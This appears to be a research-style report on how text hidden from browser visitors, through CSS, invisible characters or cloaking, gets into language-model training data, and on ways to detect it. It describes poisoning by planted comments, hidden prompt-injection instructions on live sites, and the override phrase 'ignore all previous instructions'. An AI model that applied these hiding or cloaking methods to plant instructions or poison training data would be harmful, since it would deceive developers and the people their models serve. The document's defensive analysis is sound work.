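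The sentence would be missing from the displayed page whether it was hidden or the library had deleted it. The auditor cannot tell which happened by visiting the page, and should be about as suspicious afterwards as before. Checking the HTML that the crawler stored would settle whether the sentence was on the page at the time. Comparing that HTML automatically with a rendered copy is one of the methods for finding hidden text.

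An old copy in the Internet Archive can show whether the page has changed, but Dodge and colleagues found that the archive had indexed only about 65% of the C4 addresses they looked up. A browser showing an archived copy also applies any stylesheets the archive saved, so it may hide the sentence just as it does on the live page.

Some datasets, including the Pile and OpenWebText (an imitation of GPT-2's training data), don't record page addresses, according to Elazar and colleagues. To find the page a sentence came from, an auditor has to search the web for the sentence, and may not find the page if the search engine ignores hidden text.

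Image captions are easier to check. LAION's English collection gives the address of each picture, not of the page around it, so an auditor can open the picture and compare it with its caption. If the picture shows a stall of paperbacks and the caption describes a giraffe reading a newspaper, the mismatch is obvious. The comparison is unreliable if someone has replaced the picture since LAION listed it.

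### What benchmark annotators mark

The annotators who mark the main content of web pages for testing extraction tools also influence which text gets into training data, although they are not looking for poisoned text. Keeping hidden text can raise or lower a tool's test score, depending on what the annotators had on screen and how they recorded their choices.

*AICC* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes how people annotated WebMainBench, a set of 7,887 pages, 90% of them drawn at random from Common Crawl. One annotator marked each page, a second corrected the result, and a senior inspector settled any differences. The annotation tool highlighted the selected parts of the page in blue on the left and showed a preview on the right. The team threw out pages that rendering problems had made impossible to interpret. The annotators therefore seem to have worked from the displayed page, though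 the paper does not state this outright.

However, the annotators selected parts of the HTML tree. Suppose the book sale page has an article element containing the visible paragraph about Saturday and the hidden one about the giraffe. An annotator who clicks on the whole article selects both, so the hidden paragraph becomes part of the correct answer and a tool that removes it scores slightly lower. If the annotator clicks only on the visible paragraph, the hidden one counts as an error and a tool that removes it scores higher. The preview might alert the annotator to the hidden paragraph, but only if it displays text that the original page hides.

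WebMainBench's rules also count user comments and discussion threads as main content, so a tool that leaves out comments scores worse. Yet comments are the easiest place for an outsider to plant text.

Older benchmarks record the correct extraction differently. One from 2017 labels each text leaf in a page's HTML tree as content or boilerplate, so a hidden sentence gets its own label. CleanEval, from 2007, provides the correct text with only basic markup. Ma and colleagues' summary of these datasets covers their sources and formats but not what the annotators saw.

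A language model can also do the labelling. To train their extractor, MinerU-HTML, Ma and colleagues had a large model label the blocks of 870,945 pages. They gave it simplified HTML that kept only the class and id attributes. This simplification would have removed any `display: none` in a paragraph's own tag, so neither the labelling model nor the extractor trained on its labels had the most direct sign that the paragraph was hidden.

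In a published comparison of two extractors, MinerU-HTML and Trafilatura, the model DeepSeek-Chat-V3 judged their output on 10,000 pages. It received the original HTML and the two extracted texts, but no picture of the page. When MinerU-HTML had extracted more text, the judge preferred its version in 75% to 98% of cases, depending on how much more. Most of the extra text was probably real content that Trafilatura had lost, since the judge was instructed to check for missing content. But an extractor that keeps hidden paragraphs also produces longer text, and the published instructions don't include checking whether a visitor could see it.

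Text extraction that closely matches human annotators' choices does not reliably produce good training data. Li and colleagues note that Trafilatura matched human selections clearly better than jusText did, but models trained on either tool's output performed about equally well.

### What the leading laboratories do

These audits all cover datasets that anyone can download. When Elazar and colleagues wrote in 2023, the developers of GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 had revealed little about the sources, size or contents of their training data. A year later, in their FineWeb paper, Penedo and colleagues described the recipes for such datasets as closely guarded trade secrets. These descriptions are now two to three years old and cover only what companies published, not what their staff did.

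Large AI developers may check their data much more thoroughly than academic auditors can. They can pay readers and run a language model over every document, and because they hold the original crawl, they can look up the stored HTML behind any suspicious line. They may also do none of this, since general test scores would give them no reason to. A published list of filters would show the automatic steps, but not whether an employee who finds a strange sentence checks the stored HTML or just opens the live page.

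## Finding and removing text that browsers do not show

A developer who holds the original crawl can search it for text that browsers do not show. The fastest methods check the HTML and add almost no computing time to extraction. The slowest take a screenshot of every page in a browser and read the words from the image. The slower methods find more hidden text, but every method also flags text that site authors hid for good reasons. The developer then has to delete the flagged sentence, drop the whole page or set the page aside for checking.

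### Rules on styles and attributes

A program can delete hidden elements before it extracts text. It parses the HTML, checks each tag for a hiding rule such as `display: none`, zero opacity or the `hidden` attribute, and removes the matching elements and everything inside them. Some extractors already make a few of these checks. On the Elm Street Library's book sale page, this would remove the giraffe sentence. A more thorough program also reads the style block at the top of a page and works out which elements its rules affect. This would also remove "The library opens at ten" from the opening-hours page.

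Neither version catches text that an external stylesheet hides. Both would also have trouble detecting low-contrast text. Among the hidden instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found on live sites, low contrast was much more common than `display: none`.

These rules can also delete words that visitors see, such as a visible element inside a hidden one or text marked `aria-hidden`. According to the Web Almanac (2025), HTTP Archive's yearly report based on browser tests of millions of sites, about 66% of sites use `aria-hidden` on some of their content. Much of that content is decoration, but a rule that deleted it all would affect about two-thirds of the sites in a crawl.

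Text meant only for screen readers causes the opposite problem, because it is hidden but usually harmless. WordPress' *The CSS class screen-reader-text* gives the standard code for it, which puts the text in a box one pixel wide and high and clips the overflow. A rule that removes text in one-pixel boxes would catch the instruction Saxton hid that way on the fake council page, but it would also catch the "Skip to content" link on many WordPress sites. Losing those links would hardly affect a language model, but other screen-reader text explains what a button or link does, and the page may make less sense without it.

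### Invisible characters

Removing invisible characters with a search-and-replace after extraction takes just as little computation. The program can also count them, since a page with a zero-width space in every other word is worth inspecting.

Persian text and some emoji need these invisible characters. The Scottish flag emoji, for example, is a black flag followed by invisible tag letters, so deleting the letters leaves a plain black flag. A program should therefore keep each character where it is needed, such as between two Persian letters, and delete it elsewhere. Writing those exceptions is probably most of the "significant effort" that Liu and colleagues expect this kind of hidden text to require from developers.

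Look-alike letters need a different check. A program can flag words that mix alphabets, such as "paypal" with a Cyrillic "а", but it will also flag "μm", the usual abbreviation for micrometre. Neither check detects the giraffe sentence, because it is written in normal letters.

### Comparing several extractors

Extractors treat hidden elements differently, so a sentence that appears in one tool's output but not in another's may be hidden. For example, if Resiliparse's main-content mode drops a hidden sentence and jusText keeps it, comparing their outputs will flag it. Dataset builders who already run several extractors to collect more text could make this comparison at little extra cost.

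The list would also be full of visible text, because the tools disagree about tables, menus and program code. A developer who kept only the sentences that every tool returned would remove a few hidden lines but lose most tables.

None of the common extraction tools applies external stylesheets, so agreement between them isn't evidence that text is visible. Before the test with the council page, Saxton had tried several extractors, and all of them kept hidden text.

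### Reader comments and changes between crawls

Graf and colleagues propose three ways for developers to defend against planted comments, but have not tested any of them. None requires a browser.

They suggest that extractors recognise reader comments and either remove them or put them through separate filters, for instance for quality or age. Based on their figures, if an extractor recognised and removed nine comments in ten, the inclusion probability would fall from 0.13% to 0.013%, and an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would have to try about 1.9 million pages instead of 190,000. Removing comments would also discard useful text, such as corrections to an article or answers to a technical question.

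Developers could also flag pages where anyone can post without an account, or give them less weight in training. HalfLife's figures suggest that this would affect under 1% of pages. It would do nothing about text that a site's owner hides.

The third proposal is to compare copies of the same page from different crawls and treat pages with new comments as riskier. The comparison could also cover hidden text. If the library's webmaster adds the giraffe sentence in May, it will appear in May's HTML but not April's, whether or not the stylesheet hides it. But pages often change for ordinary reasons, and the comparison can't catch text that was already in the first copy.

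Graf and colleagues also suggest that sites require accounts, limit how fast people can post, and use moderation tools that flag repetitive comments. WordPress runs most of the pages with comments, so changing its default settings could protect many sites.

### Comparing the code with the displayed page

To find text that an external stylesheet hides, a program has to load the page in an automated browser. It can then compare the text the browser displays with the text an extractor produced. Here is one more page from the library:

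```html
<html>
  <head>
    <link rel="stylesheet" href="site.css">
  </head>
  <body>
    <a class="screen-reader-text" href="#times">Skip to the times.</a>
    <h1 id="times">Story time</h1>
    <p>Stories start at three on Monday.</p>
    <p class="note">The library owns a giraffe.</p>
    <p class="pale">The giraffe is called Agnes.</p>
    <h2>What to bring</h2>
    <p class="panel">Bring a cushion.</p>
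    <p id="news"></p>
    <script src="site.js"></script>
  </body>
</html>
```

The stylesheet, site.css, sets the "note" and "panel" paragraphs to `display: none`, makes the "pale" one transparent and applies WordPress's rules to the link for screen readers. The script, site.js, writes "Monday's stories are cancelled." into the empty paragraph. It also opens the panel about cushions when a visitor clicks the heading above it.

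Suppose an extractor reads the HTML without applying the stylesheet or running the script, and keeps every sentence. The program then loads the page, lets the script finish and reads the body's innerText. The table also shows the text a person could read in a screenshot of the page.

| Text | Extracted text | innerText | Picture of the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip to the times. | Yes | Yes | No |
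| Story time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stories start at three on Monday. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The library owns a giraffe. | Yes | No | No |
| The giraffe is called Agnes. | Yes | Yes | No |
| What to bring | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bring a cushion. | Yes | No | No |
| Monday's stories are cancelled. | No | Yes | Yes |

Subtracting innerText from the extracted text leaves two sentences, a false one about owning a giraffe and one with useful advice about cushions, which visitors can read after a click. The comparison doesn't distinguish between them. It also misses the text about Agnes, because innerText includes transparent text.

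Checking the computed style of each element would detect the paragraph that mentions Agnes, because its computed opacity is zero. Clicking the headings before reading the page would stop the program from treating the sentence about cushions as hidden. Both steps add time per page, and the program still needs other checks for text under a picture or in the same colour as its background.

Subtracting the extracted text from the text the browser shows leaves the cancellation notice, which visitors see but the extractor missed. This is probably the more valuable result for most developers, because a model trained on the static copy would learn that the stories start at three on Monday, even though they were cancelled.

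### Reading a picture of the page

Optical character recognition (OCR) software reads letters in an image. Comparing the words it reads in a screenshot of a page with the words in the page's code can reveal hidden text, whatever method hides it. On the story-time page, this comparison would catch both giraffe sentences, but also the cushion advice and the link for screen readers.

*PhantomLint* uses OCR to look for hidden instructions to language models. It checks each piece of text in a document against ten typical phrases, such as "ignore all previous instructions", using a model that also recognises similar wording. If a piece looks suspicious, the program crops a picture of the page to the area where that text should be, reads it with OCR and lists the words that are in the code but not in the picture. It crops the picture because the same words may be visible elsewhere on the page. OCR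 can read some text that people can't, such as nearly white letters on white, so the program blurs low-contrast areas first.

Toby Murray, who wrote the program, tested it on 26 invented documents that covered nine ways of hiding text, including a font whose letters are all blank. The program found the hidden instruction in all of them. It also found at least part of the hidden instruction in all 113 real documents that contained one, 24 of which were web pages. In 3,257 papers from a machine learning conference, it raised three false alarms (0.092%), all caused by OCR errors.

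That rate would not hold for a general search for unseen text. The phrase check comes first, so the program never compares most of a document with its picture. It would ignore every sentence on the story-time page, including the two about the giraffe. Without the phrase check, every OCR mistake and every closed tab could cause an alarm. The conference papers were also PDFs, which have no tabs or menus, and only two of the tested web pages had visible instructions that could have caused a false alarm.

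On a 2021 laptop, Murray's program took an average of 68 seconds per conference paper and 44 seconds per shorter real document. At 44 seconds a page, checking the 2.2 billion pages in one Common Crawl release would take a single laptop about 3,000 years. A developer with thousands of machines could finish sooner, and the program is a prototype, but OCR is more practical for pages that a faster check has already flagged.

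### Why old pages are hard to check

All the browser methods need the stylesheets and scripts that the page had when the crawler saved it. The archive's record of the story-time page would not include site.css or site.js. If a browser opened that record without them, both giraffe sentences would appear in black text, and the comparison would find nothing hidden, with no sign that anything had gone wrong.

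The developer could fetch site.css from the library's server today. But if the library has redesigned its site, the new file may have no rule for the class "note", and the giraffe sentence would appear again. A new rule could also hide a paragraph that used to be visible. Scripts are even less reliable, because they may depend on the date or request information that the server no longer has.

Reloading the whole page avoids mixing old code with new files, but the page may have changed, moved or disappeared. Some sites also treat a second visit differently. For *Cloak of Visibility*, Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues (2016) bought ten cloaking programs from underground sellers. Two of them could show each visitor the real page only once in a set period, and anyone who returned within 24 hours got the version for crawlers. A developer who reloaded such a page to check it could receive the same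 text as the crawler and conclude that nothing was wrong.

The best time to check whether text is visible is during the crawl. A crawler that renders pages could record which words were visible and save that information with the HTML. The record would take little storage, but nobody can reliably add it to old static crawls.

### How much harmless text the checks would flag

*SEO* (2025), the chapter on search engines in HTTP Archive's Web Almanac, gives some idea of how far the code and the screen differ. It compares the number of words in a page's original HTML with the number visible after scripts have run. For desktop home pages, the medians were 340 and 413 words, a difference of 18% of the visible total. For mobile home pages, they were 316 and 378, or 16%.

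The typical home page therefore displays more words than its HTML contains. However, these are net figures, so they can conceal a lot of hidden text. If a page's HTML has 340 words, a stylesheet hides 60 of them and a script adds 133, the visitor sees 413. The comparison shows a gain of 73 words but doesn't show that 60 were hidden.

Much of the text that disappears is probably in tabs and folding panels. The Web Almanac's earlier *SEO* edition, for 2024, suggests that mobile pages show fewer words partly because their layouts often put text in these elements. The panels may hold answers to common questions or product details, which developers want to keep. The same edition found a smaller gap on inner pages than on home pages, and on longer pages than on shorter ones. This is somewhat reassuring for training data, which contains mostly long text.

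Planted text is rare by comparison. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed instructions to AI systems on about eight pages per million in Common Crawl. Even if only one page in ten has harmless hidden text, which is probably an underestimate, a check that found all hidden text would flag 100,000 harmless pages for every eight with instructions. Dropping every flagged page would waste a lot of usable text. Deleting only the hidden sentences would remove much less, and a developer with plenty of text might accept that loss, though one running short of web text would have less reason to.

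### What search engines learned

Hidden text was a problem for search engines long before it was one for language models. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, traces white text on a white background to people trying to improve their search rankings, and reports that it has now appeared in a US court filing.

A search engine that reads only a page's HTML can't detect white text. In 2014, Google announced that its indexing system had started running scripts and displaying pages much as a browser does. The system can now read information that scripts add, although the Web Almanac warns site owners of possible delays. Google still used some text that was out of sight after it began rendering pages. By 2023, it had finished moving to an index based mainly on the mobile versions of pages, where closed panels are common.

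Rendering did not stop cloaking either. Invernizzi and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, studied cloaking after Google had begun to render pages. The cloaking programs they bought cost between $167 and $13,188. The six most sophisticated checked a visitor's network address and declared browser name, and three of those also checked whether the visitor ran JavaScript. One seller charged $350 a year for a list, updated twice a day, of 54,166 addresses belonging to search engines and other crawlers.

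*Detecting Cloaking in Web Pages* (2006), a note on a talk by Baoning Wu of Lehigh University, explains that detecting cloaking requires a second copy of the page. Invernizzi and colleagues later fetched each page with 11 combinations of browser and network, including home and mobile connections, and repeated each fetch three times.

The repeats showed how much a page varied by itself. For things such as the set of images on a page, the researchers measured the difference between two copies, A and B, as:

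difference = 1 − (items in both A and B) ÷ (items in A or B or both)

They then divided the difference between the crawler's and the browser's copies of a page by the usual difference between copies fetched by the same kind of visitor. If the crawler's copy differs from the browser's by 0.12 and two browser copies differ by 0.10, the ratio is 1.2 and the page probably just changes between visits. If the two browser copies differ by 0.01 instead, the ratio is 12 and the page is suspicious.

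A program trained on these and other measurements classified 95.5% of 94,946 labelled pages correctly, with a false alarm rate of 0.9%. The researchers then applied it to pages linked from searches and advertisements for products such as luxury goods and weight-loss products. It found cloaking in 11.7% of the top 100 search results and 4.9% of the advertisements.

Those subjects attract fraud, and cloaking is much rarer on the web as a whole. Suppose that 100 pages in a million are cloaked and the program finds them all. At a false alarm rate of 0.9%, it would also flag about 9,000 pages that are not cloaked, so nearly 99% of its alarms would be false.

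The method would also struggle to detect a single planted sentence. Fraudsters usually show visitors a completely different page from the one they send to crawlers, such as a shop instead of an article. But if a server sends a crawler 200 ordinary sentences plus one about a giraffe, the formula gives a difference of only 1 − 200 ÷ 201, or about 0.005. A changed headline or a new advertisement would produce as large a difference.

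Invernizzi and colleagues suggest using real visitors' browsers for the comparison, because a server can't easily treat them as crawlers. Duan, Wang and Lee built such a system in *Cloaker Catcher* (2017), which *PhantomLint* names as a forerunner. Invernizzi and colleagues warn that such systems raise privacy problems because they share information about the pages people visit.

### Rendering at the scale of a training set

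At least one large developer, Apple, already renders web pages to collect training data. Apple crawls hundreds of billions of pages and describes loading full pages in an automated browser, running their scripts and simulating visitors' actions. Its 2025 report does not give the share of pages it renders this way.

Apple says it renders pages in a browser to collect text that a static crawl would miss. Rendering alone doesn't remove text that the browser hides, and Apple's description of its web data doesn't mention removing it or give any costs or speeds. But running the browser is the hardest part of checking for hidden text, so a company that already does this should need little extra work to read the styles at the same time.

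HTTP Archive's crawl gives a rough idea of the work involved in loading pages in a browser. For the Web Almanac (2025), HTTP Archive tested 16.2 million sites and processed 244 terabytes of data. The Web Almanac attributes an earlier limit of two pages per site to limited resources. Common Crawl's November 2026 release has about 136 times as many pages as HTTP Archive tested sites, although HTTP Archive also runs performance tests that a training crawl would not need.

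If each page takes five seconds, one browser would need 11 billion seconds, or about 350 years, to process 2.2 billion pages. Finishing in a month would require about 4,200 browsers running at once. That is a lot of computing power for a nonprofit that gives its data away, but little compared with what a leading company uses to train a model.

### Whether rendering would close the gap

A crawler that renders pages and checks which text is visible would remove most text hidden by stylesheets, including external ones. It would also recover visible text that static crawls miss. Manic (2026), in *A Third Of Fintech Is Invisible To AI Agents*, measured the home pages of 274 financial technology companies and found that 36% delivered less than 80% of their content without JavaScript.

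Running scripts also lets in text that a static crawl would miss. The automated browser loads one version of the page, in one window and for a few seconds, and a script can display words there that few people would encounter. Those words would pass a visibility check because they were on the screen. The cause can be innocent, such as a notice that appears only in very wide windows. Corbetta, Invernizzi and colleagues (2014), in *Eyes of a Human, Eyes of a Program*, point out that people can easily understand some scripted or pictured content that programs can't analyse, while other content deceives people but not programs.

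Cloaked pages would be the larger remaining gap, because text planted in the crawler's copy can pass a visibility check. RedUSERS's *Esconden publicidad en la web* (2026) reports a related practice: sites put advertising for AI systems only in the Markdown versions of their pages. A Markdown file has no stylesheet to check, and visitors to the ordinary page never receive the advertisement. Developers who request Markdown to save work would collect this advertising, but they could avoid it by collecting only the rendered HTML.

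Rendering would still make hiding text harder. Anyone who can edit a page, including a careless contractor or an intruder with a stolen password, can put a sentence under `display: none`, but cloaking usually requires control of the server and a way to recognise the crawler. Comparing the crawler's copy with one fetched through an ordinary home connection would make hiding text harder still, but would require at least one more fetch per page.
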